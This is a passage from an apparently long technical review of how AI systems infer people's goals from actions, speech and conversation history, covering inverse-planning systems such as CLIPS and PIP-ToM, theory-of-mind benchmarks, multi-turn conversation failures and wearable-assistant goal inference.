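| First step left | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.73 |
| Second step left | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.88 |
| The question | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

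The question moves the belief towards clearing the table, but the two steps outweigh it. This result depends on the rationality parameter, β. With β at 0.1, the two steps raise the probability of tea only to 0.60, and the question lowers it to 0.43, so clearing the table becomes the more likely goal. With β at 2, the steps raise the probability of tea above 0.999, and the question makes almost no difference. β therefore also sets how much actions count relative to words, much as the weights did when a robot combined speech with pointing.

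### CLIPS: a person who plans for two

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) applies inverse planning to people who both act and give instructions. Its system, CLIPS, approximately solves an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share the same goal and costs, but only the person knows the goal. The assistant has to infer the goal to help.

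Finding the best pair of strategies for such a game is intractable in general, and the solution may require more strategic skill than people have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead fix a model of how the person behaves. The game then becomes a POMDP for the assistant, with the person's goal as part of the hidden state.

In this model, the person is a cooperative planner who works out a joint plan for a given goal, covering their own actions and those they expect from the assistant. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each action in the plan. The program starts with a range of possible values for β and updates their probabilities too.

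The person may also speak at any step. To calculate the likelihood of an utterance, the program simulates the joint plan several steps ahead and picks out important actions, such as handing over a key. It forms possible commands from small sets of these actions. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to use those words to express each command, and the program averages these estimates, giving more weight to commands that the plan makes more likely. The program uses the language model only to make these estimates, not to infer the goal.

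This design also weakens the independence assumption behind the product rule, since words and actions need to be independent only once the joint plan is known. Both depend on that plan, so the program can represent someone who asks for one key while walking towards another.

#### Why the assistant ignores its own actions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why the assistant should not use its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, even though the joint plan includes them. Suppose the assistant has not moved yet. If the person's goal required help, the joint plan would probably have the assistant moving by now, so the assistant would treat its own inactivity as evidence that the person doesn't need help.

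The error can grow quickly. Suppose waiting has a probability of 0.9 under a goal that needs no help and 0.3 under a goal that needs help. Three turns of waiting would raise the probability of the first goal from 0.50 to 0.96, although the person had done nothing to suggest it.

CLIPS avoids this by treating the assistant's actions as interventions, meaning changes the assistant makes to the world. It includes the effects of these actions when it predicts the next state, but counts only the person's actions and words as evidence about the goal.

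#### Helping before the goal is certain

CLIPS calculates the cost of each available action under every goal and plan it considers possible, then averages these costs, weighted by how likely it currently believes each goal and plan to be. It takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

In one test problem, a person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The person could want either a blue gem or a green gem, and only one of the doors leads to both. CLIPS favours that door, so it can help without knowing which gem the person wants.

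Suppose, as a made-up example, that the shared door leaves 10 steps to either gem, while the other door leaves 8 steps to the blue gem and 20 to the green one. If both gems are equally likely to be the goal, the expected number of steps is 10 through the shared door and 14 through the other, so the cautious choice is better. The other door is better only when the probability of the blue gem exceeds 0.83.

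This rule assigns no value to the information an action might reveal. To fix this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning over possible future beliefs, which would also let the assistant ask questions.

#### What the tests found

The researchers wrote 55 problems. Thirty were set in a gridworld, a simple map of squares with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems as possible goals. The other 25 were set in VirtualHome, a simulated household where the person might be setting a table or preparing food. In one of these, the person puts out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

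One hundred people also judged the gridworld problems, 15 each. For each problem, they chose the gems that seemed likely to be the goal and selected the best way for the robot to help. The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal.

| Method | Gridworld | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
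| Human raters | 0.67 | not tested |

No method could score 1, because the evidence in some problems fits several goals. In the gridworld, actions alone scored little better than the 0.25 that an even split among four gems would get. But adding the same actions to language raised the score from 0.55 to 0.74. An action that fits several goals can still rule out one of two readings of an instruction.

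CLIPS's judgements about goals also correlated with the average human ratings at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. In both settings, assistants that used only one kind of evidence, or that followed instructions literally, needed plans 26% to 68% longer. The person in these trials was a simulation that followed a joint plan to the goal, much as CLIPS assumes people do, so real people may be harder to help.

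GPT-4V, an early VLM, assigned the true goal a probability of only 0.29 in the gridworld. The model is now long out of date, and it received only the last frame of each animation.

### When the person is wrong about the world

Inverse planning has to use the predictions the person would make. Suppose someone wants wine and opens a fridge that contains none. If the agent reasons only from the fridge's real contents, it will conclude that the person wants something else. The agent also has to consider that the person may have expected to find wine there.

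In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) model a player who searches boxes for a hidden key. Their program represents what the player thinks as a set of possible worlds with probabilities. It averages the cost of each action over those worlds, then applies the Boltzmann rule to the averages. When the player sees that a box is empty, the program removes the worlds in which that box held the key. It thus infers the player's goal and view of the world together. A player who walks past one box to look in another probably thought the key was more likely to be in the second.

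*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind of inference from video and text. It has 600 questions about 134 simulated videos of a person looking for things at home. Half the questions are about what the person wants, and half are about what the person believes. Each question has two options, one of which is clearly more probable.

In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table without taking it. She opens and closes a cabinet, then heads in a direction that could lead to more cabinets or to the microwave. The text adds what the video doesn't show, that there is a cupcake in the microwave and none in the cabinets. The better answer is that she wants the cupcake, because someone looking for a wine glass would have taken the one on the table.

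#### How BIP-ALM reads video and text

The researchers also built a system, BIP-ALM, to answer these questions. It first converts both inputs into the same kind of symbols:

- For the video, it builds a three-dimensional map of each frame and lists the objects and how they relate in space.
- For the text, GPT-4 extracts facts, such as an apple being in the fridge, and actions, such as walking to the kitchen.
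- It merges the facts into a starting state and matches the actions in the text to those in the video. It then cuts the video into one segment per action and updates the state after each.

BIP-ALM turns the two answer options into hypotheses about what the person wants and thinks, then compares how well each explains the whole sequence of actions. It uses a language model, trained on 1,000 other simulated videos, to estimate how probable each action is given the state, the goal and what the person thinks. This avoids a planner's slow search for good actions at every step. BIP-ALM therefore has no explicit costs or β, and its training examples determine how strongly its estimates favour actions that serve the goal.

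BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly with text and video, 70.5% with text alone and 61.2% with video alone. People scored 93.0% with both. GPT-4V scored 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. It did worst when a person opened a container and closed it without taking anything, getting only 4% of those questions right. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V assumed the person wanted something inside the container, although leaving everything there suggests they did not.

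#### Two people with different goals

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 225 interactions between two people, with 900 questions that each have three answer options. For example, one person might tell another that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet. If it isn't there, the speaker may have been mistaken or lying, and the answer depends on what the speaker knew.

Shi and colleagues' system, LIMP, uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe the video in ordinary language and GPT-4o to estimate how probable each utterance, as well as each action, would be under each hypothesis. LIMP scored 76.6%, compared with 93.5% for people and 56.4% for the best model without inverse planning. GPT-4o alone scored only 53.2% even when given the correct list of actions, so poor video recognition does not explain the whole gap. Shi and colleagues argue that language models are better at producing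 a lie for someone who wants to mislead than at recognising one. Inverse planning uses the models' ability to produce lies to make up for their weakness at recognising them.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

BIP-ALM's performance depended on a small language model's estimates of which actions were probable. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, looked for a way to use a much larger model without retraining it. They trained a small model on household behaviour and compared its probabilities with those of an untrained copy. They then adjusted the large model's probabilities by the same ratio:

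adjusted probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

If training triples the probability that the small model gives to an action, for example, the large model's probability for that action also triples before normalisation. With a large model of 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), this method scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA. The same model scored 69.4% without the adjustment, while a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 75.7%, so learning how people in this simulator behave was more useful than size alone. The clearest gain was on questions about opening and closing a container, where the large model's accuracy rose from 21% to about 76%.

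These systems still relied on people to specify which mental states mattered. BIP-ALM, designed for scenarios with one person, scored 33.9% on the two-person test, about the same as guessing. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that chooses the structure of its model for each question. A language model proposes possible goals and other mental states, then estimates the probabilities that connect them to the person's behaviour. If the answer remains too uncertain, the system adds another variable, such as what the person thinks is in the fridge, or considers earlier events. It balances the answer's uncertainty, measured by entropy, against the complexity of its model.

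Low entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the program could settle on a structure that gives a confident but wrong answer. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) also uses a language model to supply parts of the calculation on demand. Its costs include the physical effort of an action and a social cost that depends on the relationship between two people.

Another weakness is that a system may reason about a person using facts that person never learned. PIP-ToM, from *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by keeping a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. For each possible answer, it checks whether the relevant person had access to a piece of evidence and whether that evidence bears on the question. It then raises or lowers the likelihoods from an existing inverse planning system. For example,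 if someone searches a place and doesn't find the object, that is evidence against them still expecting to find it there, but a cabinet nobody has opened is not evidence either way.

To test the separate records, the researchers adapted 50 stories from an existing benchmark, Hi-ToM, in which someone moves an object. In 99% of cases where the person in question did not see the move, PIP-ToM correctly identified where that person thought the object was. Without the records, it was right in 22% of these cases, and whenever it was wrong, it gave the object's real location. Removing the records also lowered accuracy on MMToM-QA's goal questions from 90% to 76%.

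The adjustments in PIP-ToM are heuristics, as Liao and colleagues note, so its final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. An agent that used these scores to decide whether to act would need to compare them with how often the inferred goals are correct.

#### Choosing a goal and naming one

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) is loosely related to these methods. It trains one VLM to propose possible goals from a video and another to select the best one, but neither calculates the cost of a plan. It treats goals and intentions as interchangeable, assuming that the people in the videos are not being deceptive or pursuing unattainable goals.

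The selection model scored 85.15% on IntentQA, a set of video questions with five options each, compared with 78.49% for people. However, the options seem to give some help, because a language model that did not see the videos scored 51.55%, far above the 20% expected from guessing.

Performance was much weaker without a list of goals to choose from, which is closer to what a household robot would face. The two-stage method scored 19.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers. A similar VLM with no extra training scored 19.8, and its answers were also closer to the references in meaning. Word overlap is a crude measure, because "make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" share no words, but these results do not show that the two-stage method is better at naming a goal without a list.

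### How do current models compare?

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two household tests. Liao and colleagues report the scores for AutoToM, PIP-ToM, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 alone, as well as LIMP's scores on MMToM-QA.

| Method | MMToM-QA, all questions | MMToM-QA, goal questions | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.0 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o alone | 44.0 | 32.3 | 63.6 |
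| GPT-5.4 alone | 73.8 | 49.7 | 85.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7 | 73.3 | 33.9 |
| LIMP | 55.3 | 50.7 | 76.6 |
| Large model steered by a small one | 81.3 | 76.9 | not tested |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 83.0 | 69.3 | 81.4 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 95.0 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 94.6 |

GPT-5.4 has closed much of the gap left by earlier models. Without any added method, it outperforms AutoToM with GPT-4o on the two-person test. On MMToM-QA, it correctly answers 98% of the questions about what a person thinks is true, but only about half of the goal questions, the same as guessing between two options. With PIP-ToM, it reaches 91%, so the main obstacle may be how it uses the evidence rather than its ability to judge individual actions.

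*CoMMET* (2026) tested models on stories about people's mental states. When the stories were given as complete text without images, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93% overall and 90% on questions about intentions. This doesn't contradict GPT-5.4's weakness at inferring goals, because reading about someone's behaviour in a story may be easier than following 36 actions through a house.

With GPT-5.4, PIP-ToM scores slightly above the human averages on both tests. The tests use simulated households and questions with a fixed set of answers, so the scores do not show that a system can infer an unlisted goal in a real kitchen.

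### The costs of inverse planning

An agent that compares every possible goal has to do more computation as the number of goals grows. CLIPS could check them all because its problems were small, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the approach stops working when there are too many goals, plans and commands.

The number of possibilities grows even faster when the agent also has to infer what the person thinks. Ying and colleagues limit it by dividing the person's certainty into a fixed number of equal portions and spreading these over the possible worlds. With three portions, there are 20 ways to spread them over 4 worlds and 220 ways to spread them over 10. If there are also four possible goals, and any of the worlds could be the real one, there are 320 combinations for 4 worlds and 8,800 for 10.

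Using a language model to propose a few likely goals avoids this growth, but the list may omit the right one. IntentVLM, for example, keeps only five candidates.

Language models also take time to run. With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM used about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) for each MMToM-QA question and 19,000 for each MuMA-ToM question. At 7,000 tokens per update, updating after each of the 36 actions in an average MMToM-QA video would use about 250,000 tokens.

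*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this work into training. The model takes a person's observed behaviour and produces several possible goals, each with a probability. A planner or language model then scores how well those goals explain the actions. The training reward combines this score with the entropy of the probabilities, so nobody has to label the true goals.

The kitchen example shows why the entropy term matters. After the person takes two steps to the left, the reward is highest, at −1.19, when the model gives tea its correct probability of 0.88. The reward would be −1.32 if the model gave tea a probability of 1, and −1.63 if it split the probability evenly. Once trained, the model can produce a belief in a single pass, without running the planner. The researchers report that it was faster and more accurate than methods that do the full calculation each time,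 and that it helped people in real time.

An agent also needs a model of the world that covers each possible goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists as limitations that it relies on hand-specified behaviour for each goal and assumes that goals stay the same. Suppose the person in the kitchen takes two steps towards the kettle, changes their mind and takes two steps back. The evidence cancels out, so the robot's belief returns to 0.50 even though the person is now heading for the tray. A robot that allowed for changes of mind would give more weight to the recent steps.

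An agent that is mistaken about the current state can reach the opposite conclusion about the goal. Suppose someone swapped the kettle and the tray after the robot last looked. The person, who knows about the swap, takes two steps left to fetch the tray. The robot predicts that these steps lead to the kettle and gives tea a probability of 0.88. With an accurate map, it would have given tea 0.12. Both distributions have the same entropy, so the robot can't detect the mistake from its uncertainty.

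Errors in reading a video have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues found that when a person only opened and closed a fridge, the VLM in LIMP sometimes reported that they had also taken something out. The accompanying text could not correct the error, so LIMP explained an action that had never happened.

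## What does the course of a conversation reveal about what someone wants?

Someone who asks a robot for a cup usually reacts to what the robot does next. They may correct it, repeat themselves, thank it or say nothing, and each reaction is further evidence about which cup they wanted.

### Carrying a belief from turn to turn

An agent can use this evidence by making its belief after one turn the prior for the next:

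new belief in g ∝ P(u | g, a) × old belief in g

Here g is a possible goal (or cup), u is what the person says or does, and a is what the agent has just said or done. The likelihood has to include a because many replies mean little without it. For example, "No" is evidence against the teacup only if the agent has just offered the teacup. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent estimates how uncertain its belief is, chooses an action, receives the reply, and updates the conversation history, the list of candidates and the belief.

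Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three cups and hears "pass me the cup". It reaches for the teacup, and the person says "no, not that one". It then picks up the mug, and the person says nothing. The likelihoods for the word "cup" are the same as before, and those for the correction and the silence are made up.

| Turn | Evidence | Likelihoods (teacup, mug, tumbler) | Teacup | Mug | Tumbler |
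|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pass me the cup" | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 2 | "No, not that one" | 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.679 | 0.226 |
| 3 | Silence | 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.881 | 0.084 |

The correction fits the mug and the tumbler equally well, but the mug is more probable because the first turn is still evidence. The teacup has a small probability because the robot may have misheard, or the person may have been talking to someone else.

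Repetition is harder to interpret. People often repeat themselves because the first attempt failed, so if the robot reaches for the teacup and the person just says "the cup" again, the repetition may be evidence against the teacup. A program that applied the turn 1 likelihoods a second time would instead raise the teacup's probability to 0.86.

People also change their minds. An agent can allow for this by moving some probability from each cup to the others before every update. With a 10% chance of a change between turns, split equally between the other two cups, the mug's probability would fall from 0.881 to 0.799 before anyone spoke again. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) describes users whose goals shift in response to the agent's reply, and who may express only part of the change unless the agent asks.

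### Four levels at which a conversation can fail

The silence in turn 3 counts as acceptance only if the person was watching. Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, built this kind of doubt into a design called Quartet. It divides a conversation into four levels, based on work by the psychologist Herbert Clark:

- **Channel:** whether the person is attending to the system, or to someone else.
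- **Signal:** which words or gestures the person produced as a message. Scratching an itch, for example, is not a signal.
- **Intention:** what the person meant by them.
- **Conversation:** what joint activity the person is proposing, and whether the listener takes it up.

Quartet uses Bayesian networks to connect the levels. One network combines a camera-based estimate of where the user is looking with confidence scores from the speech recogniser and the language parser. A separate module estimates the user's goal. A control network then calculates the probability that the conversation is working, and the probability that it has failed at each of the four levels. Quartet chooses the response with the highest expected utility.

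Errors at a low level carry over to higher levels. In one example, a visitor tells an automated receptionist about a friend on the third floor and asks whether to call him or whether the receptionist can get him. The recogniser garbles the words, so the most likely goal becomes "seeking directions", with a probability of about one half. A system that considered only the intention level might start giving directions. Quartet also considers that the visitor is facing the camera and that the words were hard to recognise. It infers that the problem is probably in the signal and asks the visitor to repeat the request.

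A system can also recognise words well when they are meant for someone else. Paek and Horvitz's other prototype, Presenter, changes slides by voice. When the speaker faces the audience, the microphone still picks up clear speech, but the speaker is probably not addressing Presenter. It ignores this speech if it also finds no likely command in it.

The same reasoning applies to the silence in the cup example. Suppose there is an even chance that the person is watching, and that someone who isn't watching stays silent 90% of the time whichever cup they want. The likelihood of silence is then 0.80 if the person wants the mug and 0.55 if they want one of the other cups, so the probability that they want the mug rises to only 0.75, instead of 0.88.

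Repeated corrections are evidence about whether the conversation is working, as well as about the user's goal. If a user keeps correcting Presenter even though its recogniser has high confidence, it becomes less likely that the system misheard the words and more likely that it misunderstood the intention. At first, the best response is to confirm its guess with the user. After the third turn, the whole conversation is likely enough to have failed that Presenter starts troubleshooting or gives up. Paek and Horvitz show this behaviour in example runs but give no success rates, and they initially set up the networks by hand.

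### Tracking what people have agreed

Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean practical agreement, which includes both the goal and how the agent intends to reach it. They do not suggest that agents understand as people do. A system that tracks common ground has to record what people have said and whether others have accepted it.

VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *TRACE*, describe a system that does this live for three people who are using a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks. It works in four steps:

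1. It transcribes the speech, detects the blocks and extends a cone from any pointing finger to find the block the person means.
2. It replaces words such as "this one" with the name of that block, so "this one's 10" becomes "red block's 10".
3. It extracts the claim (red = 10) and uses the words and tone of voice to classify the utterance as a statement, an acceptance, a doubt or none of these.
4. It updates three lists: open questions, evidence and agreed facts. A statement adds a claim to the evidence, an acceptance moves it to the facts, and a doubt moves it back. If someone just says "yeah", the system applies it to the latest claim.

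The researchers compared the lists with human annotations using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two lists. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives averages over four groups, alongside results from an earlier method that ran after the conversations ended, used human annotations, and considered only utterances that expressed a position on a claim.

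| List | TRACE, live | Earlier method, from human annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Evidence | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Agreed facts | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Facts and evidence combined | 0.33 | 0.93 |

With clean input, the earlier method found nearly all the right claims but still put few of them in the list of facts. Recognising that a group has accepted a claim is therefore hard even with an accurate record of what everyone said and where they pointed.

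Live processing introduces errors that carry into later steps, much as in Quartet. When one participant said "okay, I guess this one's 10", TRACE identified the red block and extracted the right claim, but then misclassified the statement as an acceptance. The claim was not yet in the evidence, so there was nothing to accept and the system recorded nothing. Replacing the automatic transcripts with correct ones raised the average combined score from 0.33 to 0.42, and correcting the pointing raised it to 0.43.

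*Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which each person has different information. Three "directors" each see one side of a Lego structure and together instruct a builder, who can't see any of the sides. The researchers annotated the speech, gestures and actions by hand, then gave the annotations to language models and to a program based on logical rules. The program assumes that people believe what they see and say, and that their actions reveal their intentions. When at least two people accept a claim, it becomes common ground between them.

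Zhu and colleagues tested whether each method could predict the structure on the table, assuming it reflects what the group has agreed. For the final structure, Qwen3-4B scored 0.67 on the Dice coefficient, Llama-3.2-3B 0.47, the rules 0.37 and GPT-5-mini 0.25 (with GPT-5 filling in when GPT-5-mini left out part of its answer). After individual turns, no method averaged more than 0.14. These are small or older models, and the structure is an imperfect measure of agreement because a group can agree on a block before anyone places it.

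### Learning a partner's shorthand

The examples so far have assumed that a word's likelihoods stay the same throughout a conversation, but partners who work together develop their own vocabulary. In the first of two experiments in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, 49 pairs communicated by text. One person described scenes made of block towers, and the other rebuilt them. Over four rounds, references to single blocks fell from an average of 7.3 per trial to 3.6, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Phrases like "upside down U" replaced "two blocks placed horizontally side by side". The vocabularies of different pairs also became less alike.

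In the second experiment, 20 pairs wore augmented-reality headsets in separate rooms. The instructor recorded speech and hand movements, and the builder replayed them and built the tower from real blocks. The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to 98% in the fourth, while the instructions became shorter. Most instructors introduced a name for a tower in the first round, usually near the end of a message, after describing its blocks. In later rounds, they used the name near the start. Some names, such as "alligator" for a C-shaped tower, would have puzzled an outsider.

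Instructors also changed how they used gestures. For single blocks, they moved towards short phrases such as "this way", completed by a gesture. For whole towers, they increasingly gave the position in both words and gestures, which emphasised what had changed since the previous round. Instructors differed in how they described block positions. Eight of the 20 came to rely more on gestures to complete vague wording, while four moved towards words alone and eventually stopped gesturing.

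An agent has to infer what a partner's expressions mean as well as what the partner wants. The researchers' model represents the agent's beliefs about meaning as probabilities over possible lexicons, which match expressions to towers and parts of towers. With five expressions and five meanings, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 lexicons, and each starts with a probability of 1/120. When the partners successfully use an expression, the model applies Bayes' rule to raise the probability of every lexicon that fits that use. If the agent became certain of one expression's meaning, 24 lexicons would remain. Knowing two meanings would leave six lexicons, and knowing three would leave two.

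In simulations, the model's instructions became shorter over the rounds, as people's did. The model also reproduced the split between people who preferred gestures and those who preferred words, but this was not a prediction, because the researchers had fitted the model's cost settings to those same people. The model does not explain how people come up with a new name or gesture, and an agent with a larger vocabulary could not compare every possible lexicon.

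### When a new instruction arrives mid-task

A person may also give a new instruction while the agent is still carrying out the last one. Suppose a robot is on its way to the kitchen to fill the kettle when someone says "wipe the counter". It makes sense to do both on the same trip. If the robot has already left the kitchen, it should probably make a separate trip later. The agent therefore needs to know how far it has got as well as what the person said.

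*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can fuse a new instruction with the current plan, queue it for later, interrupt the current task or ask for clarification. It asks for clarification when the action or location is unclear. Otherwise, it divides the existing plan into segments, each beginning with a move to a new location, and looks for a segment at the location the new instruction requires. A language model checks for conflicts and chooses where in that segment to insert the new steps, without reordering the existing ones. Each step also has a label for whether the robot can stop immediately, only at a safe point or only after finishing the step, so that it doesn't drop what it is holding.

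The researchers tested CIRRA on 120 written household scenarios, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model. CIRRA chose the intended response in 74.2% of them, compared with 59.2% for the same model choosing directly and 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the plan. With a 32-billion-parameter model, CIRRA's advantage over choosing directly was much smaller (91.6% versus 87.5%). CIRRA still protects the existing plan, whereas one of the rewriting methods dropped or reordered pending steps in 84 scenarios.

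Most of CIRRA's mistakes came from converting the request into structured steps. When the researchers supplied the correct steps, it scored 100%, but the intended responses followed the same rules as the system, so this is not independent evidence that people would agree with its choices. In 125 trials on a humanoid robot working at two tables, excluding failed grasps, CIRRA chose correctly 95.6% of the time and always interrupted at the right moment.

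CIRRA's four responses do not include cancelling a task. The system is designed to keep the existing steps of a plan, even when a person removes a goal ("Actually, leave the kettle") or replaces one ("make it coffee"). It can fit a new request into the plan, but it doesn't estimate whether the person still wants the earlier one.

### Losing the goal over many turns

Language models often do worse when a request arrives in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. For a maths problem, the user might first ask how long someone needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then say in later turns how many snowballs that person wants and how fast the snowballs melt. The 15 models averaged about 90% with the full instruction and 65% when it arrived in pieces.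 They tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

Newer models still show a gap. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19 for the older GPT-4o. To test how much a model's own replies contribute to the gap, they replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same and generated a new final answer. In tasks with a right or wrong outcome, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to choose which software functions to call and made results worse for writing code, perhaps because it removed earlier drafts that contained useful work.

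Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the models did not always give the same answer twice. To check, Li and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-14B, to regenerate answers in 40 conversations with and without the edit. The edited versions scored much higher on average. An agent makes a mistake when it relies on its own earlier guess as if the user had confirmed it. CLIPS avoids a similar mistake by not counting its own actions as evidence of the user's goal.

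In those tests, the user's goal stayed the same. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also tested conversations in which the user revised a detail, such as changing New York to Brooklyn, or switched to a related task, such as booking a restaurant after finding it. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% |
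| Two details revealed later | 96.0% | 76.0% |
| Two details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% |

Switching tasks caused the largest loss of any single type of change. The agent has to drop the old task but keep the details that still apply. Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT 5.1, to state the user's current intent during the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. Restating the correct intent to GPT 5.5 at every turn raised its database score after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% for a single message. So part of the loss came from failing to track the goal, and part from failing to act on it when the older context was still present.

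Changes to a request seem to cause agents more trouble than conversation length alone can explain. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found much smaller losses in conversations that had the same number of turns but no changes. Agents often left out a goal that the user had withdrawn. But when the user replaced one value with another, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place, as if an agent told to "make it two sugars" had changed the number of cups.

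The simulated users in the test by Laban and colleagues may make models look worse than they would with real people. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that these users did not correct a model's mistaken assumptions, though a real person might. It attributes the drop in performance mainly to a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean, and reports that using a separate component to rewrite the user's messages recovers much of the loss.

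Nearly all these findings come from text conversations. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether multimodal personal agents could still use earlier evidence as the state of the conversation changed. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions with the right supporting evidence in all three states tested, while the open models deteriorated much more. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 26 questions late in a long conversation but recovered after the system condensed the history, possibly because the shorter version made some of the evidence accessible again.

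## How well can a wearable assistant guess a goal that was never stated?

Smart glasses with a camera and microphones could let an assistant offer help before the wearer asks. For example, if the wearer drops a can into a recycling bin and then stands looking at a block of styrofoam, the assistant might offer to look up whether styrofoam is recyclable.

Inferring an unstated goal is harder than interpreting a request. Someone who says "pass me the cup" has shown that they want help now and roughly what kind, and the assistant can ask about any unclear words. The person with the styrofoam has sent no message, so this is keyhole recognition in Kautz's terms, and the assistant has to rely more on the scene, its prior and whatever else it knows about the wearer.

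*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes WAGIBench, a test of how well a model can guess a wearer's unstated goal. The model receives first-person video, speech, data from the wearer's apps and a record of past behaviour, and must name the digital action the wearer would want at that moment, such as a web search, a timer or a message. The researchers, who work at Meta, call this action the goal, though strictly it is an intention.

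### Recordings with a known goal

To score a guess, researchers need to know what the person wanted. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, earlier collections of first-person video lack this information and contain few moments when an assistant would be useful, such as someone leaving home without their keys. They therefore wrote 165 scripts, each with a reference goal as the correct answer. In one script, about recycling, participants put one object in the bin and keep a different kind of object in front of them. The reference goal is to look up whether the second object is recyclable.

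The final collection has 3,477 recordings by 348 participants, who wore Meta's Aria research glasses. Three people reviewed each recording for quality and marked the part that followed the script. The researchers cut 264 hours of video to 29, an average of about 30 seconds per recording.

The video and sound are real, but the app data is synthetic to protect privacy. A language model generated calendars, messages, notes, searches, videos, maps and music for fictional people. The app data includes a relevant clue, such as a calendar entry for a trip, for 856 recordings, and only irrelevant material for the other 2,621.

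For past behaviour, models receive written descriptions of up to five other recordings by the same participant, along with what the participant wanted each time. In 535 cases, one of these recordings follows the same script as the current one, and the rest are distractions.

Veerabadran and colleagues compare WAGIBench with PARSE-Ego4D, a larger test from 2024 with 19,255 questions about 10,133 videos. PARSE-Ego4D's correct answers come from a language model that read narrations of the videos, and its multiple-choice scoring ignores details such as which item to search for. Another test, EgoToM, tests reasoning about mental states from first-person video, and a language model wrote its incorrect answer choices. A scripted goal is more reliable than a language model's guess, but it is still an assigned goal rather than one the wearer formed.

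### Choosing a goal from a list

In the multiple-choice version, a model picks the reference goal from four options. The three wrong options are goals from other recordings, which the researchers selected by how similar in meaning they were to the right answer. Easier questions use goals from the least similar 80%, and harder ones use goals between the 95th and 99th percentiles of similarity. The researchers left out the closest goals because some might also be correct. They also chose wrong options that differed from one another.

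For example, if the right answer is to search for how to train a dog to sit, the harder options include searching for tree care and for uplifting dog videos. The easier options include playing a morning meditation and adding chicken to a grocery list.

Eleven people answered these questions for a subset of the recordings, with three people per question. On the harder questions, they scored 93% and the best model scored 84%. On the easier ones, they scored 97% and the model 91%. The subset includes only recordings where sight and sound were enough, because people found the app data and histories too long to read, so these scores don't show how well people could guess a stranger's goal from something like a calendar.

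### Writing the goal without a list

A real assistant isn't given a list that contains the right answer. In the second version of the test, models had to choose a type of action from a template and fill in the details themselves. A language model then scored each answer 1 if it was very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant. The table shows the average scores as percentages on the full collection, when models had all four kinds of evidence. The multiple-choice column covers both the easier and the harder questions.

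| Model | Choosing from four | Writing the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7 | 55.0 |
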